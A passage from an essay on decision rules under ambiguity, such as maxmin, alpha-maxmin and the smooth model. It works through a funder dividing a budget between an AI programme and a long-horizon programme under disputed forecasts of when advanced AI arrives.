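Ordinary expected utility theory adds an independence axiom, under which a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. The maxmin funder violates this axiom. When the whole budget must go to one programme, the funder prefers the AI programme, whose lowest expected value is 3.6, to the long-horizon programme, whose lowest is 1.6. But if half the budget is already committed to the AI programme, the preference reverses, because spending the other half there too gives a lowest expected value of 3.6, while spending it on the long-horizon programme gives 5.

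Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the usual independence axiom with certainty independence, which applies only when the third option has the same value in every state. If half the budget goes to a project worth 3 whatever the date, the funder compares 0.5 × 3.6 + 1.5 = 3.3 for the AI programme with 0.5 × 1.6 + 1.5 = 2.3 for the other. The order stays the same because a constant cannot offset the weakness of either programme. Gilboa and Schmeidler think their axiom is easier to accept than the usual one, partly because a mixture with a constant is easier to picture. They also note that the usual axiom does not account for hedging.

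Their uncertainty aversion axiom requires a preference for mixtures. If the funder ranks two allocations equally, any mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Suppose a partner organisation adds 2 units of good to the long-horizon programme's results, so that the programme yields 2 after an early arrival and 10 after a late one. Its lower expectation rises to 3.6, the same as the AI programme's. An even mixture of the two programmes yields 6 in both outcomes, so the maxmin funder prefers it to either programme alone. A funder with a single q who valued the two programmes equally would value any mixture of them the same.

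A person's preferences satisfy these five axioms if and only if the person is a maxmin chooser for some closed and convex set of distributions. (A closed set includes its edges.) The set is unique if the preferences also satisfy the sixth axiom, which rules out indifference between all options.

The set in the theorem comes from the person's choices, so it need not match the set of forecasts the funder assembled. Suppose a funder whose forecasts included every q from 0.2 to 0.8 would exchange the AI programme for a guaranteed 4.4 units of good but for no less. These choices fit a set whose lower end is 0.3, since 2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4. Nehring (2016) makes a more general complaint about such theorems, that no formal argument can get from a person's choices to the psychology behind them. A funder can learn from the axioms what following maxmin would commit them to, but the axioms give no reason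 to put any particular forecast in the set.

### The saddle point

Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their result also supports an older rule from statistics. In 1950, Abraham Wald proposed that an experimenter who has no prior distribution, or does not know it, should minimise the largest expected loss. One can picture this rule as a game in which the funder chooses x to maximise the expected value and an imaginary opponent chooses q, within the permitted range, to minimise it.

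The game's equilibrium is x = 0.5 and q = 0.375. If the opponent chooses q = 0.375, every division of the budget has an expected value of 5, so the funder gains nothing by changing x. If the funder splits the budget evenly, the expected value is 5 under every forecast, so the opponent gains nothing by changing q. This pair is called a saddle point because the expected value is at a maximum with respect to x and at a minimum with respect to q.

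*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves that, under broad conditions, a decision problem with a closed and convex set of distributions has a saddle point. The maxmin choice is then also a best choice under one distribution in the set, the one where the highest achievable expected value is lowest. A funder with a single value of q can expect the larger of 2 + 8q and 8 − 8q. This is 6.4 at q = 0.2 and 8.4 at q = 0.8, and it reaches its minimum of 5 at q = 0.375. The maxmin funder's value is therefore 5, the same as for a funder with q = 0.375.

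The two funders still act differently. For the funder who sets q = 0.375, every allocation is equally good, so that funder might as well give everything to one programme. Only the even split is worth 5 whatever q is. Grünwald and Dawid use the term "equalizer rule" for a choice with the same expected result under every distribution in the set.

A funder who considered only the three published forecasts, with q at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, would also choose the even split. But none of those forecasts has q = 0.375, so there is no saddle point until the funder adds their mixtures. Adding the mixtures doesn't change any lower expectation.

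### When dividing the budget is a hedge

The even split works because the two programmes do badly under different forecasts. The philosopher Lara Buchak states this condition exactly in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* (2023). In her example, a donor can divide $200 between two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is of the more effective kind and 1 unit if it is not. Each charity's chance of being the more effective kind is either 0.25 or 0.75, and the donor doesn't know which. Giving everything to one charity therefore has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5 units.

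If one charity's chance is 0.75 whenever the other's is 0.25, giving $100 to each is worth 3 for certain, and a maxmin donor prefers it. If both chances could be 0.25 at once, the divided gift may be worth only 2.5, and the donor gains nothing by dividing. Buchak's condition is that the sum of the two chances must have a smaller range across the set than their separate ranges added together. She shows that without this, an ambiguity-averse donor never strictly prefers to divide the money. Since the funder's set varies only in q, this means the two programmes' prospects must move in opposite directions as q rises.

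The average of the two programmes' values is always 5, but a funder who kept only the range for each programme could not see this. The AI programme's value runs from 3.6 to 8.4 and the long-horizon programme's from 1.6 to 6.4, so the ranges alone would allow an average anywhere between 2.6 and 7.4.

Buchak separates this motive from ordinary dislike of risk. A donor who dislikes risk has a reason to divide money between two equally promising charities unless they are bound to succeed or fail together. Dividing the long-horizon money between a new academic field and an institutional reform, for instance, makes it less likely that all of it fails. But both projects are worst at q = 0.8, so the division does nothing about the ambiguity over dates. (She first assumes that the world apart from the donation is free of risk and ambiguity, and the best hedge can change when it is not.)

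Hedging can fail even when the forecasts disagree about which programme is better. Suppose the AI programme is replaced by one that yields 1 if arrival is early and 7 if it is late. The new programme's expected value is 7 − 6q, which is higher than the long-horizon programme's when q is above 0.5.

| | At q = 0.2 | At q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| New programme | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Even split | 6.1 | 1.9 |
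| Long-horizon programme | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Every allocation now has its lowest expected value at q = 0.8. The lower expectation is 1.6 + 0.6x, where x is the new programme's share, so the funder gives the new programme the whole budget. The saddle point has moved to the edge of the range, and the maxmin funder makes the same choice as someone who is sure that q = 0.8.

### Whether the most extreme forecast decides

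Critics object that maxmin lets the most extreme forecast determine the choice, and they are right in the case of the new programme. If the funder's range ran from 0.2 to 0.51, maxmin would still give the new programme the whole budget, even though its expected value would be only 0.02 higher than the long-horizon programme's at one end of the range and 0.6 lower at the other.

The complaint is only partly right when the funder can hedge. Lowering the bottom of the original range from 0.2 to 0.05 would change nothing, so the funder is not deferring to the most extreme forecast. But a single forecast on the far side of the break-even probability can still lead the funder to move half the budget out of a programme that all the other forecasts favour. With a range from 0.37 to 0.9, the even split is better than the AI programme by 0.04 at the bottom and worse by 4.2 at the top. In the running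 example, the expert panel's 0.2 has this effect, since without it the AI programme would get the whole budget.

Defenders can reply that such a forecast should not be in the set unless the funder takes it seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a model by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that adds an index of reliability to the set, and a funder could use such an index to exclude forecasts below some threshold. The funder would then only have to judge whether each forecast is reliable enough, rather than give each one a weight. However, a forecast that barely passes would count as much as the most reliable one. Alpha-maxmin is less pessimistic because it also gives weight to the highest expected value, but it still ignores the values in between.

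*Knightian Uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects maxmin. One of its objections is that the rule guards against ambiguity but not against risks with known odds. In its example, a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open one of its two drawers. The first drawer always pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. In the worse box, the second drawer loses $1,000 99% of the time but has the higher expected value of the two. A maxmin player who regards only the choice of box as ambiguous opens the second drawer.

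The same thing could happen to the funder. A project with a known 1% chance of doing 600 units of good, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 6 under every forecast. The maxmin funder would prefer it to the even split's guaranteed 5, and would almost certainly achieve nothing. This is a serious objection to adopting maxmin as a way to avoid bad outcomes. The rule protects the funder against relying on the wrong forecast, and a funder who also dislikes long odds has to include that dislike in the payoffs.

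The essay gives the example of a tennis match that is already over. You know that one player was far better but not which, so your probability that the first player won is either 0 or 1. The essay argues that a maxmin chooser would refuse a bet on the player of their choice even at a billion to one. But in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory a maxmin chooser likes mixtures of bets, and can toss a coin to decide whom to back. This gives an even chance of winning whoever won the match, which makes the bet extremely attractive. The example also depends on a set of probabilities that runs from 0 to 1, and the funder's set is narrower.

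The essay would put caution into the utilities instead. Someone who refuses to risk losing $898 for one extra dollar of expected gain need not have an unusual decision rule, because the loss may matter to them more than in proportion to its dollar amount. Cautious utilities could also explain why a funder divides a budget. Suppose a funder is sure that q = 0.5 but cares about the square root of the total good done. The best share for the AI programme is then 5/6 instead of the whole budget, and a stronger dislike of bad outcomes would bring it closer to one half.

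Utilities cannot explain everything that maxmin can, though. Each of Ellsberg's bets pays either 1 or nothing, so no change in how much people value those two results will make the common preferences fit a single distribution. Someone who finds those preferences reasonable needs another rule. The essay treats its uncertainty about probabilities as ordinary uncertainty, so on its view no other rule is needed.

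Snowden (2019) argues that people choosing on behalf of others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare, which in simple cases means giving to only one charity. A maxmin funder can agree whenever the probabilities are known, since with a single q of 0.5 maxmin also gives everything to the AI programme. Snowden and the maxmin funder disagree about what to do when there is no single expectation to maximise. The even split does 1.4 units less good for the beneficiaries than the best allocation if the panel's 0.2 is right, and 3.4 units less if Kokotajlo's 0.8 is right.

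## Counting the grant's effect or the state of the world

The even split guarantees that the grant does 5 units of good, but it doesn't guarantee any particular outcome for the world, which may be in much better shape after one arrival date than after the other. A cautious funder therefore has to decide whether to be cautious about the difference the grant makes or about the total value of the world, grant included.

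With a single probability q of early arrival, it doesn't matter whether we count only the grant's effect or the whole state of the world. Let G be how much better the world would be, without any grant, if arrival is late rather than early, and set the world's value after an early arrival to zero. Counting the state of the world then adds (1 − q)G to the expected value of every allocation, so their ranking doesn't change.

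With a set of forecasts, the background adds a different amount under each. If G is 4, it adds 3.2 at q = 0.2 but only 0.8 at q = 0.8. The even split has an expected effect of 5 under both forecasts, so the expected total is 8.2 at q = 0.2 and 5.8 at q = 0.8. The funder can raise the lower total by moving money into the AI programme.

### How the background changes the split

If the AI programme gets a share x, the total is 10x after an early arrival and G + 8 − 6x after a late one. As before, the maxmin funder makes the two totals equal if any division of the budget can do so. Setting 10x = G + 8 − 6x gives

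x = (8 + G)/16.

| G | AI programme's share | Total if early | Total if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 100% | 10 | 22 |

Above 8, the world is better after a late arrival however the funder divides the money, so the AI programme keeps the whole budget. Below −8, the long-horizon programme gets everything. (All this assumes that the range contains the break-even probability. If every forecast favours the same programme, that programme gets the whole budget whatever G is.)

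A G of 8 is small, equal to the good that the whole budget would do in the long-horizon programme after a late arrival. Hardly any funder has a budget whose effect is comparable to the gap between two futures for the world, so for most funders only the sign of G matters. Someone who fears a hurried transition to advanced AI will think G is large and positive. The worst forecast for the world is then q = 0.8, and a maxmin funder who counts total value will act exactly as if q were certain to be 0.8. Such a funder who mainly thinks of the diseases that AI could cure decades sooner may think G is large and negative, and will then act as if q were certain to be 0.2. With square-root returns, the AI programme's share would be about 96% in the first case and 24% in the second.

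*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice with the same structure. Catalina can build relationships with two political parties before an election, and afterwards she can improve the nation's welfare in proportion to her relationship with the winner. Each party's chance of winning is ambiguous. If she dislikes ambiguity in her own effect, she will befriend both parties. If she dislikes ambiguity in how the nation fares, she will tend to befriend only the party whose victory would be worse for the nation, since that is when it will most need her help.

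A funder may have no view about whether early or late arrival would be worse. Suppose one kind of world is worth 50 and the other −50. Two combinations are then especially bad: early arrival is worse and q is 0.8, or late arrival is worse and q is 0.2. The background is worth −30 in both, and the even split is again the maxmin choice. But if one combination were worse than the other by 4.8 units or more, the whole budget would go to the programme that does more good in the worse combination, and nobody could estimate backgrounds on this scale that closely.

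### Insurance and lottery tickets

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*, Buchak treats this as an exception to the case for dividing a gift. Suppose charity A distributes vitamins that work against a disease the population may have, while charity B's vitamins make healthy people healthier. If the disease would make the world 3 units worse, a gift to A insures against an existing risk. A donor who dislikes risk in the total will then give A the whole $200. Buchak finds the same exception for ambiguity, since a gift to one charity may reduce ambiguity already in the world.

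A background that varies enough can remove the reason to hedge in another way. Buchak cites a result by Christian Tarsney on backgrounds that are widely dispersed and have large tails, meaning a substantial chance of extreme values. Against such a background, giving everything to the charity with the higher expected value can be at least as likely as splitting the gift to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. In that case, even a donor who dislikes risk should give everything to that charity.

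Buchak also compares three kinds of programme in a world where a catastrophe is worth −100, an ordinary future 0 and a wonderful one 100. A steady programme, such as distributing bed nets, adds about 1 unit in the ordinary future. Existential insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.01. An existential lottery ticket, such as a project to settle Mars, raises the probability of the wonderful future by 0.01. Each programme adds 1 unit in expectation.

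A donor who dislikes risk gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last. Ambiguity aversion has a different effect. Suppose the insurance and the lottery ticket might each change the relevant probability by anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Each then has an expected gain of between 0.5 and 1.5, while the steady programme still adds 1, so a donor who dislikes only ambiguity prefers the steady programme. That donor is indifferent between the other two, because a gain in expected value counts the same wherever it comes from. Buchak remarks that, when the average benefits are equal, only someone who is ambiguity-averse can prefer the steady programme to both of the others, though many people with that preference would probably say that they dislike risk.

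Her comparison treats how well the programmes work as ambiguous, but the chance of catastrophe may be ambiguous too. Suppose that chance is somewhere between 5% and 15%, and the insurance cuts it by a tenth, whatever its value. For simplicity, let the steady programme add exactly 1 and ignore the wonderful future.

| | Catastrophe at 5% | Catastrophe at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| World without a grant | −5 | −15 |
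| With the steady programme | −4 | −14 |
| With the insurance | −4.5 | −13.5 |

The insurance adds at least 0.5, compared with 1 for the steady programme, so a maxmin donor who counts the difference a grant makes chooses the steady programme. A maxmin donor who counts total value chooses the insurance, because it does the most good in the more dangerous world. If the insurance instead added 1.5 at 5% and only 0.5 at 15%, making it less effective in the more dangerous world, both donors would choose the steady programme.

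Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use this distinction to defend work on the far future against the complaint that its effects are too ambiguous. The complaint assumes that the donor dislikes ambiguity in the difference the grant makes. But estimates of near-term extinction risk already run from around 1% to 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness makes the state of the world more ambiguous than that. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish that ambiguity aversion favours such work. That would require showing that the work helps most under the most pessimistic forecasts.

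### Sufficient work and necessary work

An analysis on a discussion forum, following an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, looks at when ambiguity aversion favours work on extinction risk. A donor can fund either that work or a nearer-term project worth 1 unit, and avoiding extinction is worth 100 units. In one case, the extinction-risk work is sufficient, meaning it is sure to prevent a catastrophe but may not be needed. In the other, it is necessary, meaning a catastrophe is certain without it, but it may fail. The entries are total values.

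| | Sufficient: needed | Sufficient: not needed | Necessary: succeeds | Necessary: fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer-term project | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction-risk work | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If a cautious donor knows that the extinction-risk work is sufficient, they fund it, because it guarantees 100 while the nearer-term project might leave the world with only 1. If they know only that the work is necessary, they fund the nearer-term project, because it guarantees 1 while the extinction-risk work might leave nothing. On this analysis, donors are more likely to know that such work is necessary than that it is sufficient, so ambiguity aversion tends to count against funding it.

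That conclusion depends on an extreme set of probabilities. In the necessary case, the lower expectation of the extinction-risk work is the higher of the two if every forecast gives the work more than a 1% chance of success. It is also hard to believe that one donor's contribution is necessary in this sense, since catastrophe would then be certain if the donor gave to something else.

The result for the sufficient case also depends on counting total value. If the work is not needed, the world is worth 100 without any grant, so the work makes no difference, while the nearer-term project adds 1 whether or not a catastrophe follows. A donor who is cautious about the difference the grant makes would therefore fund the nearer-term project whether the other work was sufficient or necessary.

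The forum analysis then gives a general condition involving four outcomes. From best to worst, they are a good future plus the project's benefits (w), a good future alone (x), the project's benefits followed by a catastrophe (y), and a catastrophe alone (z). A commenter could not see how a key step followed from the ranking w > x > y > z, and the author conceded that it also relied on what the four outcomes mean. The missing premise is that the nearer-term project adds the same amount whether or not a catastrophe follows, so that w − x = y − z. This holds for the numbers in the table, where both differences are 1. It would be false of a project whose benefits grow over generations, since a catastrophe would cut them short. The criticism does not affect the two simple cases, which need only the ranking.

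### Caring about the world or about one's part in it

A small bet brings out the appeal of counting total value. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you already stand to win $100 if a ball from Ellsberg's urn of unknown composition is red. You may now add a bet on black, either from that urn or from the one with known odds. Adding the bet on the unknown urn means that you win $100 for certain. Taken alone, that bet is the more ambiguous of the two, but somebody who refused it for that reason would be protecting the bet instead of their money. (Greaves and MacAskill think ambiguity aversion is irrational anyway. Their point here is that people who have it should direct it at the right thing.)

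Greaves and colleagues make a moral version of this criticism. They see benevolence as the wish for the world to go better, and they think people who are averse to making no difference put their own role ahead of the people they mean to help. In one example, Jon hears of a landslide. If it is severe, he can save six people, but 14 will still die. If it is mild, he can save two, and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would save more lives.

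Jon's hope is harmless, since he should help in either case and cannot choose whether the landslide happens. Under uncertainty, though, a similar concern can affect what people do. Greaves and colleagues show that donors who are risk-averse about the difference they themselves make will sometimes reject an option that gives the world a better distribution of outcomes. They concede that ambiguity aversion need not lead to such choices, so this particular argument does not apply to the maxmin funder.

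A donor might reply that benevolence is not the only respectable motive, and that it is natural to want one's sacrifices to have achieved something. Greaves and colleagues accept that this desire explains much of what people do. But they doubt that it makes sense for someone who hoped to find meaning in being benevolent, because that person would be settling for a "semi-egoistic halfway house". They don't say that these preferences are always wrong. In a talk with the same title, Greaves recommends using the language of making a difference carefully rather than giving it up.

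The charge of self-regard seems less fair if a foundation counts its own effect because it has some idea how to estimate that effect. Nobody knows the total value of the world after 2039. When G is large, the maxmin funder needs to know only the sign of that value, but its whole budget would then depend on whether early arrival would be good or bad, and well-informed people disagree about that. This is a practical reason for counting the difference made, but it doesn't show that the even split is better for anyone.

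Counting the difference has its own practical problem, because it requires something to compare with. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is very sympathetic to caution about one's own effect, but objects that the usual versions privilege a default option, such as doing nothing or carrying on as before. He finds this hard to reconcile with caring only about consequences, and thinks it biases people towards inaction, since almost any intervention might backfire.

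The running example supports his point. The even split is the maxmin choice if the default is to leave the money unspent. Suppose instead that the funder has planned to give the AI programme a share d, and compares every other allocation with that plan. Changing the share to x makes an expected difference of (x − d)(16q − 6), which is negative at q = 0.2 if x is above d, and at q = 0.8 if x is below d. Every change therefore looks worse than no change under some forecast, so the funder keeps the existing plan, whether it gives the AI programme nothing, 30% or everything. Counting total value avoids this, because the value of the world does not depend on what the funder had planned.

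St Jules suggests several repairs. One is to compare each option with a random choice among all the options, so that none has special status. If the options are all the possible divisions of the budget, with every share equally likely, the average share is one half and the maxmin funder again splits the budget evenly. If the only options are to back one programme or the other, the funder picks the AI programme, because its worst shortfall against the random choice is 1.4, compared with 3.4 for the long-horizon programme. St Jules acknowledges the drawback that the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

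### One donor in a community portfolio

Other people's grants are part of the background too. Buchak points out that if others have given at least $200 more to charity A than to charity B, a donor with $200 who is averse to risk in the total will prefer to give all of it to B, because this reduces the risk in everyone's combined giving. Buchak notes that similar reasoning applies to ambiguity.

Suppose that nine other donors, each with a budget the size of the funder's, have put a share y of their combined money into the AI programme. Their grants do 90y units of good if arrival is early and 72 − 54y if it is late. Leaving aside everything else in the background, G is 72 − 144y, and the formula gives

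x = 5 − 9y.

The funder should put its whole budget into the AI programme if the others have put in 40% of theirs, 95% if they have put in 45%, and nothing if they have put in 60%. It divides its budget only when the others' share is between about 44% and 56%, and the ten budgets combined are then split evenly. A community can therefore hedge even if few of its members divide their own budgets.

Donors who are each cautious about the difference they make themselves will miss this, sometimes with a worse result for everyone. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with the same two urns. Bussaba saves lives if her chosen urn yields a black ball, and Rochana does so if hers yields a red one. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save more lives if both choose the unknown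 urn than if both choose the known one. But if each is sufficiently averse to ambiguity in the number of lives she saves herself, both choose the known urn.

Two funders in the running example can make the same mistake. Suppose each programme a funder backs uses staff time worth 0.2 units of good. A funder who divides the budget evenly is sure to do 4.6 units of good, while one who gives it all to the AI programme is sure of only 3.4. If each funder is cautious about the difference it makes itself, both divide their budgets and together do 9.2 units. If one had backed the AI programme and the other the long-horizon programme, they would have done 9.6 whatever the arrival date, so no forecast in the set justifies this small loss.

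The two funders could avoid the loss by being cautious about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues agree that such a group would not defeat itself, but ask why it should include only these donors rather than everyone. They suspect that enlarging the group leads back to caring about the world as a whole. A larger group can also balance a larger G, up to 8 with one budget and up to 80 with ten. Buchak observes that dividing the money makes sense again for interventions large enough to outweigh the background, such as everyone's donations taken together. It is doubtful that ten funders, or a hundred, could offset the gap between an early and a late arrival, so a community that counts total value may also end up backing one programme.

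A donor who wants to balance only the community's own grants has an easier task, but still needs to know what the other donors are funding. If the community's share for the AI programme is 40% and all ten donors respond by moving their next budgets into it, they will overshoot, so they would do better to agree on which of them should move their budgets.

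## Weighing worst against best: alpha-maxmin and smoother rules

A funder may accept that no single probability fits the forecasts and still find maxmin too pessimistic. Maxmin values the AI programme at 3.6, its expected value if the expert panel is right, even though its expected value is 8.4 if Kokotajlo is right. The funder can soften the rule by counting the best case as well as the worst, giving some weight to every forecast in the set, or using a narrower set when little is at stake.

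### One number for pessimism

Alpha-maxmin takes the first of these routes. It values an option at

α × (lower expectation) + (1 − α) × (upper expectation),

where α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 the funder looks only at the best case. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, trace it to work that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. Some writers put α on the best case instead. Buchak is one of them, so an α of 0.25 in her essay means the same as 0.75 here.

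If q again runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the funder counts only the grant's own effect, the AI programme alone is worth 3.6α + 8.4(1 − α), or 8.4 − 4.8α. The long-horizon programme alone is worth 6.4 − 4.8α, always 2 less. The even split is worth 5 under every forecast, so its value doesn't depend on α.

| α | AI programme alone | Even split | Long-horizon programme alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 5 | 6.4 |
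| 0.25 | 7.2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 5.04 | 5 | 3.04 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5 | 1.6 |

The funder gives everything to the AI programme if 8.4 − 4.8α is more than 5, which means α is below about 0.71, and splits the budget evenly if α is higher. When the AI programme's share x is at least one half, the budget is worth 1.6 + 4.8α + x(6.8 − 9.6α). This is linear in x, so no share between 0.5 and 1 is ever the single best choice.

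At α = 0.5, the value of a share x works out at 4 + 2x, which is exactly its expected value for a funder who is sure that q = 0.5. Anyone who adopted a set to avoid averaging the forecasts should notice that this α averages the two most extreme ones. (The match with a single distribution is not general. Frick and colleagues note that, with more outcomes, it requires a set that is symmetric around its centre. Two forecasts and their mixtures always form such a set, but three usually do not.)

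The jump at α = 0.71 comes from linear returns. If each programme's yield instead grows with the square root of its share of the budget, the AI programme gets about 96% at α = 0, 69% at α = 0.5, 60% at α = 0.6, and 50% at α = 0.71 and above.

Moving the ends of the range can change the funder's choice under alpha-maxmin, whereas under maxmin it made no difference to the even split as long as 0.375 stayed inside. If a new forecaster joins the set and raises the upper end from 0.8 to 0.9, the threshold for α rises from 0.71 to 0.75. A funder with an α of 0.73 would then move from an even split to spending the whole budget on the AI programme. If a sceptic joins instead and moves the lower end from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.57.

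### The axioms, and a problem with them

In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) aim to separate how much ambiguity a person sees from how much they mind it, which maxmin does not distinguish. The paper keeps all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion, which requires a preference for mixtures.

Ghirardato and colleagues then identify the preferences that ambiguity does not affect. A preference for one option over another is unambiguous if it still holds when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. The maxmin funder's preference for the AI programme over the long-horizon programme fails this test, because it reverses once half the budget is committed to the AI programme. The unambiguous preferences determine a set of distributions. One option is unambiguously at least as good as another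 exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. They interpret this set as the ambiguity the person perceives, and the weight on the worst case as the person's attitude to that ambiguity. Among people who perceive the same ambiguity, maxmin choosers are the most averse to it.

These axioms still allow the weight to differ from one option to another. To make it a constant α, Ghirardato and colleagues add an axiom under which, in effect, two options with the same lower and upper expectations are equally good.

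A mirror image of the AI programme would do 2 units of good if arrival is early and 10 if it is late. Its expected value would also run from 3.6 to 8.4, but it would be lowest if Kokotajlo is right and highest if the panel is right. An alpha-maxmin funder must be indifferent between the two programmes, whatever α is, because their lowest and highest expected values are the same. A funder who finds Kokotajlo a good deal more credible than the panel, but still thinks the panel belongs in the set, therefore has no way to act on that opinion.

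Eichberger, Grant and colleagues showed in *The α-MEU model* that, with finitely many possible states of the world, alpha-maxmin preferences satisfy these axioms only when α is 0 or 1. The running example has only two states, so the axioms would rule out every α the funder might use as a compromise.

With two states, the reason is easy to see from a result in Ravanelli and Svindland (2017), in *Ambiguity sensitive preferences in Ellsberg Frameworks*. They prove that when only two states are ambiguous, alpha-maxmin with α above one half is the same as maxmin with a narrower set. The funder's narrower range runs from 0.8 − 0.6α to 0.2 + 0.6α. With α = 0.75, the funder makes every choice that a maxmin funder with a range from 0.35 to 0.65 would make. Ghirardato and colleagues infer the set from choices, so their method would find the narrower range and an α of 1. (The narrower range also explains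 the threshold, since its lower end reaches the break-even probability of 0.375 when α is about 0.71.)

Eichberger and colleagues give an example with a continuum of states in which the axioms do hold, but later writers have looked for repairs that work in ordinary cases. Hartmann's *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (2021) supplies different axioms that work for every α except one half. These axioms concern pairs of options that hedge each other perfectly, such as the AI programme and its mirror image, which together always yield 12.

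Hartmann's axioms establish that a given α fits someone's choices, but other values may fit too, and he shows that the values that fit always form an interval. For example, the choices of a funder with α = 0.75 and a range from 0.2 to 0.8 also fit an α of 1 with a range from 0.35 to 0.65, an α of 0.65 with a range from 0 to 1, and every α in between, each with a corresponding range. Someone who sees only the allocations therefore cannot tell whether the funder is moderately cautious and ignores the forecasts or is very cautious and trusts them quite a lot.

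Frick and colleagues resolve this by giving the decision-maker two rankings, only one of which is based on choices. That ranking is complete and records what the person would choose if forced. The other may have gaps, because it records only the comparisons the person finds uncontroversial, which are those on which every distribution in the set agrees. An axiom linking the two requires that one option be chosen over another if it does at least as well in both the largest guaranteed result it is sure to match and the largest it might reach. Together the rankings fix both the set and α, provided that the set has more than one member.

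### Finding a value for alpha

An interview based on the two rankings could elicit both the range for q and the value of α. The interviewer first asks the funder which guaranteed amounts of good are uncontroversially worse than the AI programme and which are uncontroversially better. If the answers are "anything below 3.6" and "anything above 8.4", the range for q is 0.2 to 0.8. The interviewer then asks which guaranteed amount the funder would accept in exchange for the programme if forced to name one. If the funder names v, then α = (8.4 − v)/4.8, so an answer of 6 gives 0.5 and an answer of 4.8 gives 0.75.

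This is circular for the decision at hand. To find out whether α is above 0.71, the funder has to ask whether they would exchange the AI programme for a guaranteed 5. The even split provides a guaranteed 5, so a funder who could answer would already know which option they prefer and would not need the rule.

So α has to come from some other choice, and a bet on Ellsberg's 90-marble urn is an obvious candidate. A bet on blue wins with a chance between 0 and 2/3, so it is worth (1 − α) × 2/3 of the prize. A funder who would swap it for a known 25% chance of the same prize, but for nothing lower, has an α of 0.625. A funder with an α above 0.71 would accept a known chance of about 19%.

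This assumes that the funder takes the whole range from 0 to 2/3 seriously. Ravanelli and Svindland point out that urns with only two ambiguous colours cannot test that assumption. In two laboratory experiments they discuss, about half the participants invested as if they had a single probability, while the rest were markedly averse to ambiguity. The experimenters described this variation as differences in α, but Ravanelli and Svindland reply that maxmin choosers with probability sets of different sizes would have behaved the same way.

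They propose experiments with three or more ambiguous states, where the two explanations predict different choices, but the meaning of α changes with the number of states. If there are n ambiguous states and the set contains every distribution over them, a bet that pays 1 in one of the states is worth 1 − α. The person therefore prefers the bet to a guaranteed payment of 1/n unless α is at least (n − 1)/n. This threshold is one half for two states, two thirds for three and 0.9 for ten. Someone with an α of 0.6 is cautious when the choice is between "by 2039" and "later or never", but seeks out ambiguity when the same future is divided into three periods. A funder cannot reuse a value of α from one problem in another without checking how finely each divides the possibilities.

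Attitudes to ambiguity also vary with the topic. Ghirardato and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Tversky in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley could bet on the temperature in San Francisco or Istanbul for a prize of $100. On average, they would pay about $41 for the San Francisco bets and $25 for the Istanbul bets, even though the two bets on each city together covered every possible temperature. If familiarity matters that much for the weather, an α measured with marbles is weak evidence about the α someone would want to use for AI.

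### The smooth model

In the smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji developed in 2005, the funder gives each distribution in the set a weight. The funder then calculates an option's expected value under each distribution and applies a function that flattens as the value rises, so a gain under a distribution where the option does badly counts for more than the same gain under one where it does well. The option's score is the weighted average of the results.

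Put equal weight on q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and score each expected value v by −exp(−av), where a measures aversion to ambiguity. If the AI programme's share is x, the expected value is 6.4 − 2.8x under the panel's forecast and 1.6 + 6.8x under Kokotajlo's. Moving a little more money to the AI programme loses 2.8 per unit of share under the first and gains 6.8 under the second. At the best share these balance, once each is multiplied by the steepness of the curve at that point:

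2.8 × exp[−a(6.4 − 2.8x)] = 6.8 × exp[−a(1.6 + 6.8x)].

Taking logarithms gives a(9.6x − 4.8) = ln(6.8/2.8), so

x = 0.5 + 0.092/a,

with a maximum of 1. The last column of the table gives the guaranteed amount of good that the funder would find exactly as attractive as the AI programme alone.

| Aversion a | AI programme's share | Guaranteed equivalent of the AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 5.7 |
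| 0.25 | 87% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 59% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 52% | 3.7 |

Under the smooth model, the whole budget goes to the AI programme until a reaches about 0.18, and then the share falls gradually towards the maxmin split. A funder who would exchange the AI programme for a guaranteed 4.8 has an α of 0.75 under alpha-maxmin and an a of about 0.5 under the smooth model. Although both values come from the same answer, alpha-maxmin gives the AI programme half the budget and the smooth model gives it about 68%.

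### Whether the weights are a precise belief after all

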